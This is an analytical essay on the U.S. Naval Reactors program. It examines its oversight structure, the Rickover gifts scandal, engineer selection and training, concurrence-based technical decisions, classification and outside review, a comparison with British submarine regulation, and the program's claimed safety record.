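Naval Reactors has some protection against this. The heads of field offices often return to headquarters to fill its highest posts, so their careers depend on people in Washington rather than at the site. The evaluation every two years also tests the field office, because if 20 visitors find a serious fault in a week, headquarters will want to know why the resident staff missed it.

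But NASA describes this rotation only for the heads of the offices. Their staff may stay much longer, especially at the laboratories. Long service is useful because someone who has watched a workshop for a decade can tell when something is unusual. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives up some of this knowledge by limiting how long a resident inspector can stay at one power station, in order to keep its inspectors independent of the company.

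Rotation also does little to prevent capture at headquarters, because everyone rotates back to the same office. NASA listed the Program's long relationships with a few contractors among its strengths. These relationships probably help with quality, but they also give the companies decades to get to know the Program's leaders.

The best-known case of improper favors involved Rickover himself. A Navy board found that General Dynamics had given him gifts worth $67,628.33 between 1961 and 1977, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Freezes Contracts at General Dynamics* (1985). In May 1985, three years after Rickover retired, Navy Secretary John Lehman censured him and fined the company $676,283, ten times the value of the gifts and the most the law allowed. Lehman said many of the gifts had been Rickover's idea.

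Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* itemized some of the gifts and services from the Navy's report, which gave a slightly higher total of $68,703. They included $16,200 for 504 trips with a chauffeur, $1,871 for cleaning the admiral's suits, and diamond earrings and a jade pendant together worth $1,125. Rickover also had a standing request for 30 to 50 pounds of fresh fish at each submarine launching. According to Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep*, he admired a fruit knife with a horn handle on one visit to the shipyard and said he would like a dozen. The yard had the horn analyzed, sent for more and made the knives.

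Other contractors may also have given Rickover gifts. Lehman said the Navy had evidence of gifts from Newport News, General Electric and Westinghouse, and Time's *Gifts for the Admiral* reported that Lehman had appointed a panel to investigate them. General Electric and Westinghouse ran the two laboratories during Rickover's time, so the field offices there oversaw companies that may have been giving gifts to the offices' own director.

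Rickover admitted taking gifts but denied ever favoring a contractor, and General Dynamics said the gifts had not affected how he handled its contracts. His conduct partly supports these statements. In December 1977 he told a congressional committee that General Dynamics's Electric Boat division might have filed fraudulent claims for cost overruns, and the Navy referred the case to the Justice Department. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government's attorneys and the FBI recommended indicting the company and two of its top officials. Higher officials overruled them, and the department closed the case in December 1981 without bringing charges. Earlier that year Rickover had accused the company of "ruthless money-making schemes" and urged Congress to consider buying the shipyards the Navy depended on.

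The dates weaken this defense. The gifts the Navy board counted ended in 1977, the year Rickover took his accusations to Congress. Veliotis, who was often at odds with Rickover, took over Electric Boat that October. Rickover's hostility after 1977 is therefore poor evidence of how he treated the company over the previous 16 years. His accusations were also about money, and an overseer who is strict about a company's bills can still be lenient about its work. Still, none of these accounts connects the gifts to a lapse in reactor safety.

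The gifts look more like an abuse of Rickover's power than like regulatory capture. According to Time, executives at General Dynamics regarded them as a cost of doing business and of keeping him happy. They had good reason to keep him happy, because his office could reject or delay so much of their work. An official with less power over the company would have found it harder to ask for gifts such as fruit knives.

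The field offices could not correct this because their separate reporting line led to Rickover, who was taking the gifts. Congress could have acted, but Rickover said he had given most of the trinkets to congressmen and their wives. The Justice Department and a House committee investigated only after he had retired.

Even then, the Navy could not punish General Dynamics very hard, because the company's Electric Boat yard was the only one building the Navy's Trident missile submarines. Lehman froze negotiations on contracts worth up to $1 billion until the company adopted a code of ethics and took steps to settle its disputed bills. But he rejected the Pentagon inspector general's recommendation to suspend three top executives from government business, and said that ending all military work with the company would be "cutting off your nose to spite your face."

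## How staff are chosen and technical decisions made

Naval Reactors gives its engineers power over other people's work, so it needs engineers who can tell good work from bad. Anyone with a checklist can confirm that a welder held the right certificate, followed the written procedure and collected the necessary signatures, but only an engineer can judge whether the procedure suited the metal and whether the joint will last for decades.

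*Naval Reactors (NR)*, a paper Krahn wrote in about 1996, calls this approach "technical direction" and contrasts it with the "management oversight" that the Department of Energy used for its other contractors. Krahn was a former Naval Reactors engineer then working for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which monitors safety at the Department's nuclear weapons sites. According to the paper, Naval Reactors wanted its engineers to be as capable as its contractors' best. Otherwise it would have to rely on the contractors' own proposals and could not see where a laboratory was weak or force it to improve.

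Rickover thought the rest of the Navy was moving in the opposite direction. In remarks quoted in Defense News' *It's Rickover Time* (2020), he complained that officers with little technical knowledge had gained power over the engineering commands, and that each of them "feels free to introduce his thoughts, questions, and desires into any technical matter." At Naval Reactors, even the managers of support work have technical training, and NASA found in 2003 that this included the director of public communications. The defense-purchasing blog Acquisition Talk argued in *Why aren't more acquisition offices run like Naval Reactors?* (2021) that leaders can delegate decisions to such an office only if it has technical experts at every level.

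### Choosing and training engineers

At first Rickover recruited experienced people from the Navy and from other government technology programs, with mixed results. The Navy moved its engineering officers to new jobs every three or four years, which he considered too short to master nuclear work. He got their assignments extended, but officers who stayed lost their chance of promotion. Some resigned from the Navy and stayed on as civilians, and others left the office. By the 1960s headquarters was hiring new graduates, training them itself and avoiding experienced outsiders.

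According to Krahn, candidates for Naval Reactors headquarters had to be in the top tenth of their class at a well-regarded school. Each then had three interviews with senior staff from different divisions. The interviewers had no set questions and might ask a candidate to solve a calculus problem, explain a principle of thermodynamics or talk about a hobby. Above all, they looked for intelligence, forcefulness and common sense. Forcefulness is an unusual quality to look for in a junior civil servant, but a young engineer at Naval Reactors may have to tell a shipyard manager twice their age to redo a job.

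The last interview is with the director, who makes the decision. Bowman told Congress in 2003 that he still did this for every member of the headquarters technical staff and every officer who joined the nuclear fleet. Rickover's interviews were notorious. In the foreword to Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), a submarine officer who had known Rickover since the 1940s called them abusive and unfair, and said they rarely touched on nuclear engineering. The officer believed their real purpose was to establish Rickover's dominance. Because the staff had already screened the candidates, those Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. If so, the final interview did little to improve the quality of recruits, and most of the useful selection happened in the earlier interviews.

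New engineers usually join as naval officers. The U.S. Navy's recruiting brochure *Nuclear Propulsion Officer Candidate* (2025) advertises a five-year position for them at headquarters. As of 2003, Naval Reactors reviewed each engineer's performance at the end of the five years and invited the best to stay as officers or civil servants.

Training takes up much of a new engineer's first year or so. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Reactors Engineer* page lists nine weeks of instruction at headquarters, two weeks at a training reactor and six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, which the Bettis laboratory runs. *Shipyard hosts Naval Reactors employees during two-week orientation program for new engineers* (Maxfield, 2024) gives the Bettis course as five months and reports that five recent graduates then spent two weeks at the Puget Sound shipyard, where they toured ships, met workers and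 tried some of the work.

The Bettis school teaches graduate-level nuclear engineering, including reactor physics, fluid mechanics, materials and instrumentation. According to Krahn, students finished the course by designing a naval reactor. Their core had to meet a performance specification and pass the office's normal safety calculations. For example, it had to shut down safely even with one control rod stuck outside the core. (Control rods absorb neutrons, and pushing them into the core stops the chain reaction.) An engineer who has struggled to meet that requirement in their own design is better able to judge a laboratory's claim to have met it.

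Graduates then have to earn signature authority, the right to approve proposals on the office's behalf. It comes in several levels, so a new engineer might approve only minor changes. A few engineers later run field offices. According to Krahn, a future head first worked with each important division at headquarters, then spent one or two years as an assistant at a site and passed written and oral examinations on that site. Many heads later return to headquarters, so some of the people who write requirements have enforced them at a shipyard.

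Many Naval Reactors staff stay for their whole careers. Bowman's section heads, the senior managers who reported directly to him, averaged more than 25 years in the Program. An engineer who helps design a pump may still be responsible for it years later, when it is wearing out at sea. Engineers therefore have a personal reason to avoid short-lived solutions.

### One recommendation, from laboratory to director

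Suppose engineers at the Knolls laboratory find that a seal in a reactor plant valve wears out too quickly and want to use a different material. NASA's 2003 account shows how their recommendation would move through the system.

The laboratory writes its recommendation in a letter without first asking what headquarters would accept. This keeps the laboratory responsible for its own technical opinion, because it cannot later say that it was only giving the customer what it wanted. Experts in every related field at the laboratory review the letter. If one disagrees, the letter must describe the objection and explain why the laboratory did not follow it. If the objection concerns reactor safety, the writers must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager. The laboratory sends the finished letter to headquarters and to interested people at the other prime contractors.

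At headquarters, a proposal for a new valve seal goes to the engineer responsible for that type of valve. The engineer is on the lowest of four levels, below a group head, a section head and the director, and may be only a few years out of the Bettis school. The engineer asks other groups for comments, questions the laboratory and consults more experienced colleagues, then decides whether to approve the seal, approve it with comments or refuse it.

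The engineer writes this decision as a letter and circulates it inside headquarters, which the staff call "tissuing" the letter, presumably after the thin paper once used for carbon copies. The engineer lists the people who must concur and those who only receive copies. Each affected technical group must give its concurrence in writing before headquarters issues a decision. For the valve seal, the engineer would probably need concurrence from the materials and fluid systems sections and from the project officer for the affected ships. Anyone who receives a copy can ask to join the concurrence list or suggest someone else for it, and project officers are supposed to watch for missing names.

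Each reviewer has to be satisfied that the decision is sound in their own field and that it makes sense as a whole. A materials engineer might accept a new seal but object that replacing the old ones would expose shipyard workers to too much radiation.

Meanwhile, a pink copy of the letter goes to the director, a practice Rickover began in July 1949. If the director has doubts, the letter goes on hold until the author, usually with the section head, has answered them. The director can also bring in reviewers the author did not think of.

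If reviewers object, they first try to settle the matter with the author, and then the section heads try. If that fails, whoever still disagrees writes a dissent. The director hears both sides and either decides or asks for more work. If the letter changes substantially, the author has to go back to everyone who agreed to the earlier version or start again with a new pink copy.

The laboratory or shipyard is supposed to speak up if it sees a technical problem, even after headquarters issues its decision. If a change affects how sailors run the plant, officers with recent experience at sea review it, and one ship may try the new procedure before the rest of the fleet adopts it.

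The system is slow, although urgent equipment problems have a quicker written procedure. Headquarters can also answer a ship by telephone, but Krahn says it must confirm the answer in writing within 24 hours. In 2003 nobody could authorize anything by email. The written record lets an engineer who wants to change the seal again in 20 years find out who agreed to the earlier change and what worried them. The office also encourages staff to write "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for technical decisions.

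One risk of concurrence is that when six people sign a letter, each may assume the others have checked it carefully. Naval Reactors tries to prevent this by keeping the author responsible for the result however many people agree. It also expects managers to look for objections when nobody has raised any. Bowman said that dissenters had no reason to fear reprisal and that he gave their opinions the same weight as the majority's. He did not say how many dissents reached him or how often the dissenter won, which would be better evidence than his assurance.

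### Why the safety section has no veto

One of the 25 sections at headquarters specializes in reactor safety. It analyzes how well each design would protect the public in an accident, records past problems and follows developments in civilian reactor safety. When a letter involves safety, this section either has to concur, like any other section, or receives a copy, but it cannot permanently block the decision.

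The safety section has no veto because a veto could make the other engineers less careful. If the section had one, an engineer with doubts about the new valve seal could send it the letter and rely on it to catch any danger. If the seal then failed, the engineer could point out that the safety section had approved it. Without that veto, the engineer has to be satisfied that the seal is safe and remains responsible if it is not. NASA saw the same trade-off in its own programs, where each additional person with a veto would reduce the project manager's authority and therefore accountability.

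Bowman illustrated the idea with a story from his earlier job as the Navy's personnel chief, when he startled a roomful of equal-opportunity staff by telling them he planned to put them out of work in a few years. He meant that a good organization should not need specialists to remind its managers to do the right thing. Yet he kept his safety section at Naval Reactors, partly as a last check that his engineers were not "normalizing" threats to safety, that is, getting used to a danger because it had not hurt anyone yet.

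The safety section has no veto, but if it has to concur and refuses, the letter cannot go out until the director has heard the objection. Every section on the concurrence list can therefore block a decision temporarily, and only the director can override it. The letter's author decides at the start whether the safety section must concur, which is a more serious weakness than the lack of a veto. An engineer who does not recognize a danger may send only a copy to the people most likely to spot it, who then have to notice the problem and ask to be included.

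NASA admired this system but was not sure whether to copy it. The options it listed for its own most critical decisions included a board on which the project manager, an independent engineering authority and an independent safety authority would each have a veto.

### Two laboratories and a seminar on Challenger

Headquarters can ask either laboratory, Bettis or Knolls, to review the other's calculations in detail. The director can also ask either laboratory's general manager for an independent opinion. Within each laboratory, safety committees review major changes and report to the general manager separately from the people doing the work. Like the safety section at headquarters, they can comment but not veto.

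This check works best if the laboratories have different habits and interests. In 2003 a subsidiary of Bechtel ran Bettis and a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin ran Knolls, so each company had some reason to look for the other's mistakes. A single company now runs both. The laboratories' engineers probably still disagree, but no rival company benefits when one laboratory exposes the other's error.

Naval Reactors also tries to teach its people how expert organizations go wrong. Since 1996 Knolls has run a three-hour seminar on the Challenger accident, in which a rubber seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets failed after a launch in cold weather. The night before, engineers at the company that built the boosters had argued against launching, but its managers overruled them. The seminar covers the technical failure and the decisions that led to it, followed by a discussion. It draws partly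 on *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's book about how NASA came to accept the damaged seals. The main lesson for managers is that they have to seek out minority opinions rather than wait for them.

By May 2003, more than 5,000 people in the Program had attended its seminar on the Challenger accident. Fifteen senior NASA managers sat in on the 143rd session that month, three months after the loss of Columbia. NASA did not require regular training of this kind for its project managers, so the Program had been studying NASA's accident more systematically than NASA had. Because the Program has had no reactor accident of its own to learn from, it also teaches the accidents at SL-1, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A seminar can show that staff know about the danger, but not that they would behave differently under the same pressure.

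### Whether expertise makes authority safe

Defenders of Naval Reactors argue that its wide powers are safe because its staff understand what they are deciding. An official who knew little about reactors might unknowingly order a dangerous change or refuse a necessary one. Experts can tell which requirements matter most, so they do not have to treat every departure from them as equally serious. Crawford and Krahn (1998), who had both worked at Naval Reactors headquarters, applied this argument in *The Demanding Customer and the Hollow Organization* to any organization that contracts out most of its work. They held that a customer who hires a contractor is no less responsible for managing the work, and so still needs strong management of its own.

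But even an expert staff cannot check everything, and headquarters does not normally review every laboratory calculation in depth. In 2003 the two laboratories had at least 2,750 scientists and engineers, or about nine for each engineer at headquarters. Expert oversight therefore depends on knowing which calculations to doubt. To help with this, the office requires different groups to do several different safety analyses, so that a mistake in one is likely to show up as a disagreement with another. This protects well against arithmetic errors and bad models, but much less well against an assumption that all the groups share.

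Shared assumptions are a danger in this office. Nearly all of Bowman's headquarters staff had arrived straight from college, taken the same course, and learned the job from people who had done the same. When Krahn described the Bettis school, most of its teachers were working engineers from the laboratory, so future overseers learned reactor engineering from the people they would oversee. That kept the teaching up to date, but it may also have passed on the laboratory's blind spots. Acquisition Talk admires the office's expertise but considers it just as well that most purchasing offices are not so closed off.

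Naval Reactors brings in information from outside. Its contractors study other organizations' accidents and receive the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notices about faulty components in civilian plants. If a naval plant uses the same component, they fix or replace it. These sources cover problems that other people have already found. Someone who had spent 20 years at a power company might also find one of the Navy's habits strange, but the office has largely chosen to do without such people in exchange for a staff who know its requirements and the reasons for them very well.

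### Rickover and his successors

For its first 33 years, the office also depended heavily on Rickover's judgment. He said that a leader should teach staff to argue forcefully for views they opposed, preferably in writing, because weak arguments are easier to spot on paper. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, Rickover enjoyed a well-informed technical argument, but anyone who was slow to learn who had the final say was likely to lose their job. These accounts are compatible, since an engineer could perhaps dispute the design of a pump with Rickover without being free to question his authority.

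Rickover's engineers could raise technical objections with him, but they had no procedure for telling him that he was too old for the job. He stayed until he was 82 and left only when the last presidential waiver of the retirement age ran out, according to The New York Review of Books. The foreword's writer says that he got rid of every likely successor and took no account of his own failing powers.

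Reagan's order partly addressed this by giving later directors eight-year terms. The rest of the system seems to have survived the change of leader. Crawford and Krahn (1998), in *The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, called the office a strong example of "institutional constancy," roughly a public organization's ability to keep its commitments over a long period. In 2003, when the office was under its third director since Rickover, NASA found that it still used many of his management arrangements from the 1950s. That year the Columbia Accident Investigation Board praised the office for encouraging people to voice minority opinions and report bad news, and said that its contractors tried to make recommendations without being influenced by headquarters.

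The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2003) also wrote to Bowman to praise the office's continuing commitment to protecting the public. It relied on Naval Reactors' own annual reports and on NASA's study, so the letter adds little independent evidence. Crawford and Krahn were writing about their former employer. The Columbia board is the most independent of these sources, and it was mainly looking for lessons for NASA. Together they provide good evidence that Rickover's methods outlasted him, but weaker evidence of how well those methods would work under a poor director.

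Rickover's successors kept the office centered on the director, and in 2003 about 50 people reported directly to Bowman, who then held the job. A director with bad judgment would have to leave after eight years, much sooner than Rickover did. But by then that director could have chosen a whole generation of engineers, some of whom would still be running the office 25 years later.

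## What is kept secret and who outside may check

Naval Reactors keeps much secret from adversaries, and therefore from the American public, because a foreign navy can read anything a newspaper prints. But the office is organized so that laboratories, shipyards and ships can hide as little as possible from headquarters, which oversees them.

A shipyard that hides a bad weld from headquarters makes an accident more likely, but hiding a new reactor's power from the Russian navy probably has no effect on safety. The harm from hiding information from the public is harder to judge, because it depends on whether competent people outside Naval Reactors can still see the work and object to it.

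### What the rules restrict

As of 2003, according to NASA, most of the office's technical requirements were classified, and so were its safety analysis reports. For these reports, analysts study unlikely but severe failures, such as too much power or too little cooling. They draw the scenarios from operating experience and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for civilian reactors, then estimate how likely each failure is and calculate what it would do to the plant and to people nearby. People who live beside a naval base cannot read these reports, although much of the equivalent document for a civilian power station is public.

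When GAO examined the classification rules for its 1991 report, the office mostly used two markings. A site had to lock documents marked "confidential restricted data" in a secure container and keep a record of who held each one. The other marking, NOFORN, meant that no foreign government could have the document without the office's approval. NOFORN documents needed only an ordinary locked cabinet, but the public could not see them either.

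A broader category, naval nuclear propulsion information, covers the design, testing, operation, maintenance, repair and administration of the plants, and the training of their crews. Some of it is unclassified, but releasing any of it to the public breaks the Atomic Energy Act and the export control rules. A training manual for a pump might therefore be unclassified but still illegal to publish. The director sets the same rules for Navy and Department of Energy sites, and no site can make exceptions.

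The office's deputy director told GAO that the secrecy protects the Navy's technical lead, slows the spread of nuclear technology, and helps keep foreign ports open to American ships. The last reason is the most troubling for safety because it gives the office, which also controls public information, a motive to keep quiet about its faults. Foreign governments admit the ships on the assurance that crews are as careful abroad as at home, so an embarrassing story could close a port even if it revealed no technology.

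GAO checked whether the office was using classification to hide problems and concluded that it was not, though it was overcautious. GAO staff read thousands of classified documents and picked out 11 that did not seem to need protection. The office's own classifiers agreed that six were not classified and lowered the marking on two more. One of the 11 described a large crane in Idaho that rolled ten feet in high winds because nobody had secured it properly. Another described an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. GAO also found unclassified papers that openly discussed asbestos, chemical spills and radioactive contamination.

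That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. GAO did not take a random sample, so the 11 documents do not show how common the mistake was. GAO also said that the wrongly classified documents contained no adverse safety information, but a loose crane and an electric shock are both safety incidents, though minor. Perhaps the sites classified incident reports out of habit, which would keep small failures out of public view even if no one meant to hide them.

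### What headquarters gets to see

Inside the Program, a ship or site may have to send headquarters an event report when something departs from normal operation. The report describes what happened and how the ship or site will prevent it from happening again, and it assigns the event to one or more of four causes: procedures, material, personnel or design. Headquarters engineers then judge whether the correction is good enough. Copies go to the director and to other organizations in the Program that might make the same mistake.

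NASA described three levels of seriousness for problems. An incident is the most serious, and the ship's captain or the head of the facility must write directly to the director about it. Local managers usually hold a formal review of a near miss, and headquarters takes part in some of these reviews. The ship or site handles lesser deficiencies itself, but visiting examiners later read how it handled them.

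The threshold for a report is low. In one case GAO read about, a worker entered a reactor compartment without one of his two radiation meters. The other meter showed no exposure, but the site filed a report because he had broken the procedure. In another case, a student at a training reactor switched the electrical supply to the wrong source before the instructor could stop him. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and the student got more training.

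According to Mueller and colleagues, laboratory employees can also raise concerns anonymously, appeal to higher managers, or bypass the company and go to the field office. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Contact Us* page also gives a number for the Department of Energy's Inspector General, who investigates fraud, waste and abuse. The Inspector General is independent of the company's managers and does not work for Naval Reactors, so this is the only listed channel that could handle a complaint about Naval Reactors itself.

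### Who can look in from outside

Several outside bodies can examine part of the Program, but none has both technical knowledge and the power to stop a reactor.

| Outside check | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its advisory committee | Classified safety analyses of new designs, and some major modifications | Cannot license or shut down a naval reactor |
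| Congressional committees | Budgets, laws and testimony, in secret session if necessary | Few people able to check an engineering calculation |
| GAO | Whatever Congress asks it to examine | Can recommend but not order |
| Environmental regulators | Air emissions, water and hazardous waste | Do not review reactor design or operation |
| Published annual reports | Radioactive releases, radiation exposure and workplace injuries | The Program writes them |

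The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review, which includes its standing panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, is the strongest technical check. No law required an outside safety review of the land-based training reactors, but Naval Reactors asked for a review of every design. In one case the Commission objected that a reactor did not meet certain limits on the radiation it might release in an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered modifications.

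The Commission has also accepted a reactor that did not strictly meet a civilian standard. GAO's nuclear engineer studied the designs of the training reactors, and GAO found that one in Idaho fell short of the rule for choosing reactor sites. The rule assumes an accident that releases 15 percent of the fission products, and at this reactor such an accident would have exposed people at the site boundary to more radiation than the rule allowed. The Commission already knew this and had decided that the reactor met the intent of the rule because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate.

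These cases suggest that the reviewers looked hard enough to find real problems. But Naval Reactors chooses whether to act on their findings, and GAO wrote only that the program had responded to "certain comments." The Commission reviews designs, not the daily work of crews and shipyards.

Congress controls the office's money and can change the law that protects it. In April 2026, for example, Houston defended the budget request before a Senate subcommittee. Senators can ask about safety at such hearings, but they depend mostly on the director for the facts, and the director has every reason to present the Program at its best.

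GAO can investigate in more depth, and in 1990 and 1991 its staff had full access to information about the Program, including classified documents. But its work on Naval Reactors is occasional and often narrow. For example, *Action Needed to Approve Advanced Test Reactor Spent Fuel Plan* (2026) concerns a Department of Energy reactor in Idaho that Naval Reactors uses for testing. Naval Reactors officials told GAO that the reactor's age was making it increasingly hard to meet their testing requirements, but the report is not a review of how safely the Program operates.

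Environmental regulators visit much more often. GAO wrote in 1991 that some had only recently gained access to the sites. From January 1988 to June 1990, New York's environmental agency inspected Knolls and its West Milton site 24 times, sometimes by surprise, and found nothing reportable. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected them seven times, sometimes jointly with the state, and reported two deficiencies. Pennsylvania cited the Bettis laboratory in July 1990 for groundwater pollution from old waste.

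Fluor Marine Propulsion's *Knolls Laboratory Environmental Summary Report* (2022) counts 105 outside inspections or visits over about ten years. About 40 were to a separate cleanup project on the same land, and some visits are listed under both the project and the laboratory. One visit was by town officials about vehicle access to a rail bed. Nearly all the others concerned air, water or waste, and none is listed as a review of reactor design. The report names only two major outside reviews of the laboratory's environmental practices, the GAO review and a 1999 review by the EPA. The EPA's only complaint was about fuel records for a gas-fired water heater.

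Where environmental law does apply, regulators can require changes to work on a closed site and penalize violations. In September 2010 workers on the cleanup project released radioactivity into the air while demolishing a building left over from plutonium research in the early 1950s. The EPA found both the project and Knolls out of compliance, required safer demolition methods, and in 2014 imposed a penalty of $155,000. Another part of the Department of Energy, not Naval Reactors, was running the project.

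The public can read the annual reports. The Program has published environmental reports since the 1960s, and Knolls has published its own since 1972. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear Powered Ships* (2026) covers six shipyards, six naval bases and two tenders, and includes measurements of harbor sediment. Other reports cover workers' radiation exposure and injuries. The Department of Energy goes too far in calling the environmental reports proof that the Program has done no harm, because the Program collects the data and writes the reports. Still, a university could sample sediment from the same harbor and compare the results, though it could not make a similar check of a reactor's cooling system.

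### Who has no authority

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, but the law that defines its work excludes facilities covered by Executive Order 12344. The Board therefore had no authority to inspect Naval Reactors, although it praised the program in 2003.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets and enforces safety rules for most American workplaces, has no authority at the laboratories either. Naval Reactors sets and enforces its own rules there, independently of the rest of the Department of Energy. Mueller and colleagues describe these rules as at least as strict as OSHA's.

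Naval Reactors' rules are sometimes stricter than OSHA's. In 1971, when OSHA announced its coming asbestos standards, the Navy adopted them, and Naval Reactors, though exempt, followed a month later. By 1991 its Knolls laboratory was taking action at a tenth of the asbestos level in OSHA's rule. The office also modifies the Department of Energy's directives where it thinks they do not fit a ship or a training reactor. It can approve such departures itself, whereas a company would need OSHA's agreement to depart from OSHA's rules.

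### The dispute at Knolls

By 1989 Knolls faced allegations that employees had received too much radiation, that reactor designs were unsafe, and that the laboratory had handled asbestos and waste badly. GAO (1980) had earlier examined 17 similar allegations by two former instructors at the Navy training reactor that Knolls managed in Windsor, Connecticut. The instructors' complaints included valves that leaked radioactive water and steam, asbestos dust, and frequent malfunctions that shut the facility down.

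Some workers also sued General Electric, which then ran Knolls, over a security policy that restricted what employees could tell outsiders. They argued that the policy kept them from raising safety concerns in public. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1991), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the workers had not shown that the policy had injured them, so it never decided whether the policy was lawful. Even a lawful policy could have silenced a cautious employee, who would have had to work out which details of a reactor fault were classified before describing it to a reporter, when a wrong guess could have been a crime.

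In August 1989 Representative Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee, asked GAO to investigate the safety allegations and whether the office was using classification to hide problems. GAO sent a memo to more than 4,000 Knolls and subcontractor employees, inviting them to bring information to its Albany office on weekends or after work. It also talked to the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. GAO staff checked exposure records, traced waste shipments through the paperwork, and took 57 air samples at Knolls and other sites to test for asbestos.

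GAO found "no basis" for the claim that conditions were unsafe, and no air sample showed a significant amount of asbestos. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association, GAO told Congress it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program" in the Department of Energy for once.

But the critics were right about some things. During three months of 1986, Navy personnel removing asbestos at the West Milton site under Knolls's direction worked in air that exceeded federal limits. Five Naval Reactors representatives investigated and blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. An employee also directed GAO to an area at Knolls that was supposedly contaminated enough to need warning signs. GAO found some contamination, well below the level that required signs, and learned that it had been higher before Knolls cleaned the area. GAO used instruments borrowed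 from Knolls for this check, which was not ideal for an independent investigation.

GAO reported that the inability to discuss the work openly had added to public mistrust, especially at Knolls. It did not examine whether employees were free to speak in public, and it made no recommendations.

Knolls did tighten its asbestos controls after 1986 and later planned to spend $30 million over ten years surveying, managing and removing the material, although the office described this as preparation for stricter federal rules. Employees now have the anonymous and direct channels described above. But when Congress extended nuclear whistleblower protection to many Department of Energy contractors in 1992, it left out contractors covered by Executive Order 12344. Since 2013 a more general law has protected employees of federal contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials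 about a serious danger, but it does not cover disclosures to the press. A Knolls employee can therefore raise a concern through several official channels but has no clear right to make the technical details public.

### The British arrangement

Britain also operates nuclear submarines in secret, but its safety regulators are separate from the organizations that build and run the submarines. The two countries' technology has a shared origin, because Britain bought an American reactor plant for its first nuclear submarine, HMS Dreadnought.

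Britain's civilian nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, licenses the company sites where the reactor work is done, such as the Rolls-Royce factory in Derby and the shipyard at Barrow. The law exempts the Navy's own bases and the reactors aboard the submarines from this licensing. A defense nuclear regulator inside the Ministry of Defence authorizes the work on them instead, under conditions modeled on a civilian license. It does not design the reactors, buy them or command the crews. Where their responsibilities overlap, the two regulators often inspect together.

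The British case shows that secrecy does not require the same office to run a program and inspect it, because inspectors can hold security clearances while working for a different office. But the separation is incomplete, because the defense regulator is part of the ministry that runs the submarines.

That ministry also decides what the public can learn. For about ten years it published the defense regulator's annual reports, which repeatedly warned of a shortage of qualified nuclear engineers. Around 2017 it stopped, citing national security. The regulator could still press the ministry about the shortage, but Parliament and the newspapers could no longer easily tell whether it was getting worse.

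An incident in Scotland shows the same weakness. In January 2012 operators found low levels of radioactivity in the cooling water of a naval test reactor at Dounreay, which pointed to a tiny breach in the metal around the fuel. The defense regulator and Scotland's environment agency learned of it that year and seem to have had the information they needed, so oversight in the narrow sense did not fail. But the public, including people living near the reactor, did not hear until March 2014, when the defense secretary told Parliament that there had been no leak and that the Navy would refuel a submarine as a precaution.

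### Whether secrecy makes people more honest

Defenders of secrecy can argue that it encourages candor. A captain who reports that a sailor opened the wrong valve knows that engineers will read the report but journalists, lawyers and foreign navies will not. If those outsiders could read it, the captain might write less or have a lawyer write it.

The number of reports fits this argument, because an organization that punished bad news would probably not produce so many. By July 1990 the nine land-based training reactors had accumulated more than 12,000 event reports in 247 reactor-years, or almost one per reactor per week. GAO read over 1,700 of them, and many concerned things as small as a blown fuse or a loose wire.

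But secrecy may not be why people in the Program report problems. The Program requires these reports, and an on-site field representative might notice if one were missing. Civilian power companies must also report events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and they do so even though it publishes the reports. In aviation, pilots have for decades sent accounts of their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes the names and makes the accounts public. This suggests that people need protection from punishment more than they need the event to stay secret. Naval Reactors offers some of that protection too. Its policy for the laboratories is to treat most errors as failures of the system, since few are reckless.

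The argument against secrecy is that it hides errors. This argument is strongest where everyone with access shares the same assumptions, which is a real risk among headquarters engineers with such similar training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's objection to a training reactor's possible releases was useful because its engineers came from outside Naval Reactors. The Soviet navy's accidents also show that secrecy is not enough to make reporting honest or reactors safe.

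Secrecy from the public probably adds little to candor within the Program, and it reduces the number of people who might catch a mistake. Naval Reactors makes up for some of this by letting cleared outsiders review its designs, but it does much less to open its operations to outside review. GAO read event reports only from training reactors on land, and no outside body appears to have published a similar review of reports from ships at sea.

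## What the safety record shows

The best-known argument for Naval Reactors is its safety record. According to the Department of Energy's 2025 overview, "there has never been a reactor accident" or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment, in more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation and over 177 million miles at sea. A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. These totals run to December 2024, when the program had 97 reactors. With that many reactors, it adds nearly 100 reactor-years annually, so the total is probably about 7,800 by now.

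Mileage is a poor measure of safety because a reactor can also fail at the dock, where some of the Soviet navy's worst reactor accidents happened. Reactor-years are more useful and are the usual basis for comparing naval reactors with civilian ones.

### What counts as a reactor accident

The overview does not define "reactor accident" where it makes this claim. The Navy's public affairs rules have used the term for an uncontrolled chain reaction that damages the core, or for an event, such as a loss of coolant, that releases a significant amount of fission products from the core. By that definition, the accidents at SL-1 and Three Mile Island would count, but a leaking valve or a ship that sank with its core intact would not.

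In 2008, for example, the Navy discovered that the submarine USS Houston had been leaking slightly radioactive water for about two years, including during visits to Japan. The leak was far too small to hurt anyone and was not a reactor accident, but it went unnoticed all that time despite the ship's highly trained crew.

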